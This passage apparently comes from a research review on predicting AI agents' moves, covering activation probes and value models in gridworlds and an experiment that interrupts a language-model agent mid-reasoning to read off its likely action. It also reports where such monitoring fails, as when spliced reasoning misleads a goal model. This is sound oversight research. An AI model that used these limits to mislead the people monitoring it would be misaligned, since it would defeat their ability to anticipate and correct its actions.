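| Four rooms, optimal planner's choice | 96.0% |

The results in the last two rows come from the same activations and training procedure. The activations therefore contain enough information to identify the best move, but the method often failed to predict the move the agent made. Some of this failure may be unavoidable, since the agent chose its actions partly at random.

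These figures do not show whether the value model predicts better than a direct model of behaviour. The control experiment changed the actions to be predicted but did not replace the value model with behaviour cloning from the same activations. A planner given the goal in the prompt would be another useful comparison, and it might do better, since the agent's moves were nearly optimal in Arghal and colleagues' grid with a door. The held-out states came from the same grid, so the experiment did not test prediction in a changed environment. A more informative experiment would fit both kinds of predictor on several layouts, move the key and the door, and compare their log losses on the agent's next moves.

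Both studies used one small model in gridworlds with four possible moves. Agents that write software choose among far more actions and usually see only part of their environment, so these accuracies are weak evidence of how well either method would predict them.

An observer of a language-model agent may also be able to read its reasoning. Okcu and colleagues interrupted such an agent at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. The probability that it chose the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 when it was interrupted in the first tenth of its reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. Interrupting the agent can predict its action without inferring a goal, but it requires access to the agent while it is working in the new environment.

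In another experiment, the researchers combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The agent gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that grid. The change was artificial and the agent had to answer at once, but the result suggests that a goal model that plans only from the current map could fail if a language-model agent carries over reasoning from before the map changed.
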